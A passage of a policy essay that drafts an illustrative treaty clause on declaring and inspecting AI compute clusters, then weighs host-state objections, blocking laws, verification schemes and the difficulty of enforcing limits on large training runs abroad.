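The following clause illustrates this division of duties. It does not come from any proposal. The treaty would need to define "covered cluster", "prohibited training run" and "Secretariat" elsewhere.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. Each Party shall declare, and admit inspectors to, every covered cluster on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns or uses the cluster.
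>
> 2. Each Party shall require companies with their headquarters on its territory, and any company whose management they can appoint, alone or jointly, to keep records of the ownership and use of every covered cluster that they run or rent anywhere. The Party shall give these records to the Secretariat.
>
> 3. No Party shall conduct, fund or specifically authorise a prohibited training run anywhere. Each Party shall forbid anyone to conduct such a run on its territory, and forbid the companies described in paragraph 2 to conduct one anywhere.
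>
> 4. A cluster declared under paragraph 1 counts only towards the declaring Party's total. A cluster in a non-party counts once, towards the total of the Party where the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
>
> 5. Nothing in this Article allows a Party to exercise its powers on another state's territory without that state's consent.

Paragraph 2 names companies, which the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out of its rule on conduct abroad. It describes a company's power over its subsidiaries without the word "control", so that "control" in paragraph 1 can keep its older meaning of a state's power over a place. The words "or rent" cover tenants.

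The clause does not cover a citizen of A who works for a company from C, so a full treaty would need a separate rule for individuals. Paragraph 4 would also give no rule for which party should count a cluster in C if two companies from different parties ran it jointly without a common parent. Paragraph 1 could require two parties to declare the same cluster if it is on a foreign military base. In these last two cases, the treaty could let the states concerned choose one of themselves to make the declaration that counts.

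### Would hosts accept it?

Host governments might object, as European governments did during the 1982 pipeline dispute, that the home state was regulating companies on their soil. A host that had joined the treaty would have a weak case, because it would have agreed to the clause and its own officials would admit the inspectors.

Even such a host might fairly object to the usage records. If B's health ministry rented chips from A's company, the company would have to tell A's government about the ministry's computing. The company could send that part of its records through B instead, and the treaty could require records only for large customers. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is roughly the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI. Records at that level would reveal a lot of ordinary research. A higher threshold would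 be less intrusive but would let a developer hide a large job by dividing it among several accounts.

The reply does not work for State C, which has agreed to nothing. State A could order a parent company to close its subsidiary's cluster there, but a court in State C could put the subsidiary under new management, as a French court did in the *Fruehauf* case. State A could then stop the parent from sending staff, spare parts or software, but the existing chips would keep working for some time.

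### What if the host's law forbids disclosure?

Some states have blocking laws, which forbid companies from obeying certain foreign orders, and many protect business or state secrets. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The home state's law could therefore require a company to hand over records when the host state's law makes doing so a crime.

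If the host state is also a party, the treaty can remove the conflict with the host's law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so the host would have to give the necessary approval or change its law. Writing that duty into the treaty would be safer, because the Vienna Convention rule binds only governments and gives little help to a company facing prosecution in the host state.

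New tools may also reduce what companies have to disclose. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that they could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. In the Oxford scheme, equipment in the data centre would produce a short code that identifies each piece of data without revealing its content. The developer would later submit the data to the neutral data centre, where computers would confirm that it matched the codes and test whether the run had followed the rules. The other side would see only the result. For a cluster in B, this could let D's developer prove what it had done without showing its model to A or B.

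The scheme is not ready. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. The scheme would also not be enough by itself for AI systems that use the internet while they work. It protects information about computing, but a blocking law might also stop a subsidiary from revealing its owners or customers.

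Secrecy is hardest to overcome at military clusters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that similar exclusions exist elsewhere. A home state that relied on its existing AI laws to collect usage records would therefore miss some of the most sensitive clusters. MIRI's draft covers military sites but allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Non-parties could ignore these arrangements and keep enforcing their blocking laws.

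### Can a home state keep a promise it cannot enforce on site?

A's police cannot enter a data centre in C, so A might be unable to fulfil a duty to "prevent" every banned run there. The sample clause requires only that A forbid its companies to conduct such runs and that A collect their records, and it can do both through the head office. The American negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly defended "control anywhere" by arguing that a state should use whatever power it has over a plant abroad.

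This works as long as the company has more to lose at home than in C. It fails if the company moves its headquarters, if the local managers refuse to obey, or if C takes over the site. It may also fail because punishment comes too late. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. At the same efficiency, 50,000 such chips working together would reach it in less than six hours. A run of that size could finish well before a party's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors, and a fine would not undo the training.

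The home state would therefore have to act before a run begins. It could require companies to get approval for every large run abroad and forbid them to provide the computing power without it. Remote switches in the chips could add some protection. MIRI's draft lists them as a possible verification method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it cannot verify. But the draft also says that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let owners get around remote monitoring, and it cites an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Even then, older chips would need new equipment, which someone would have to install in C.
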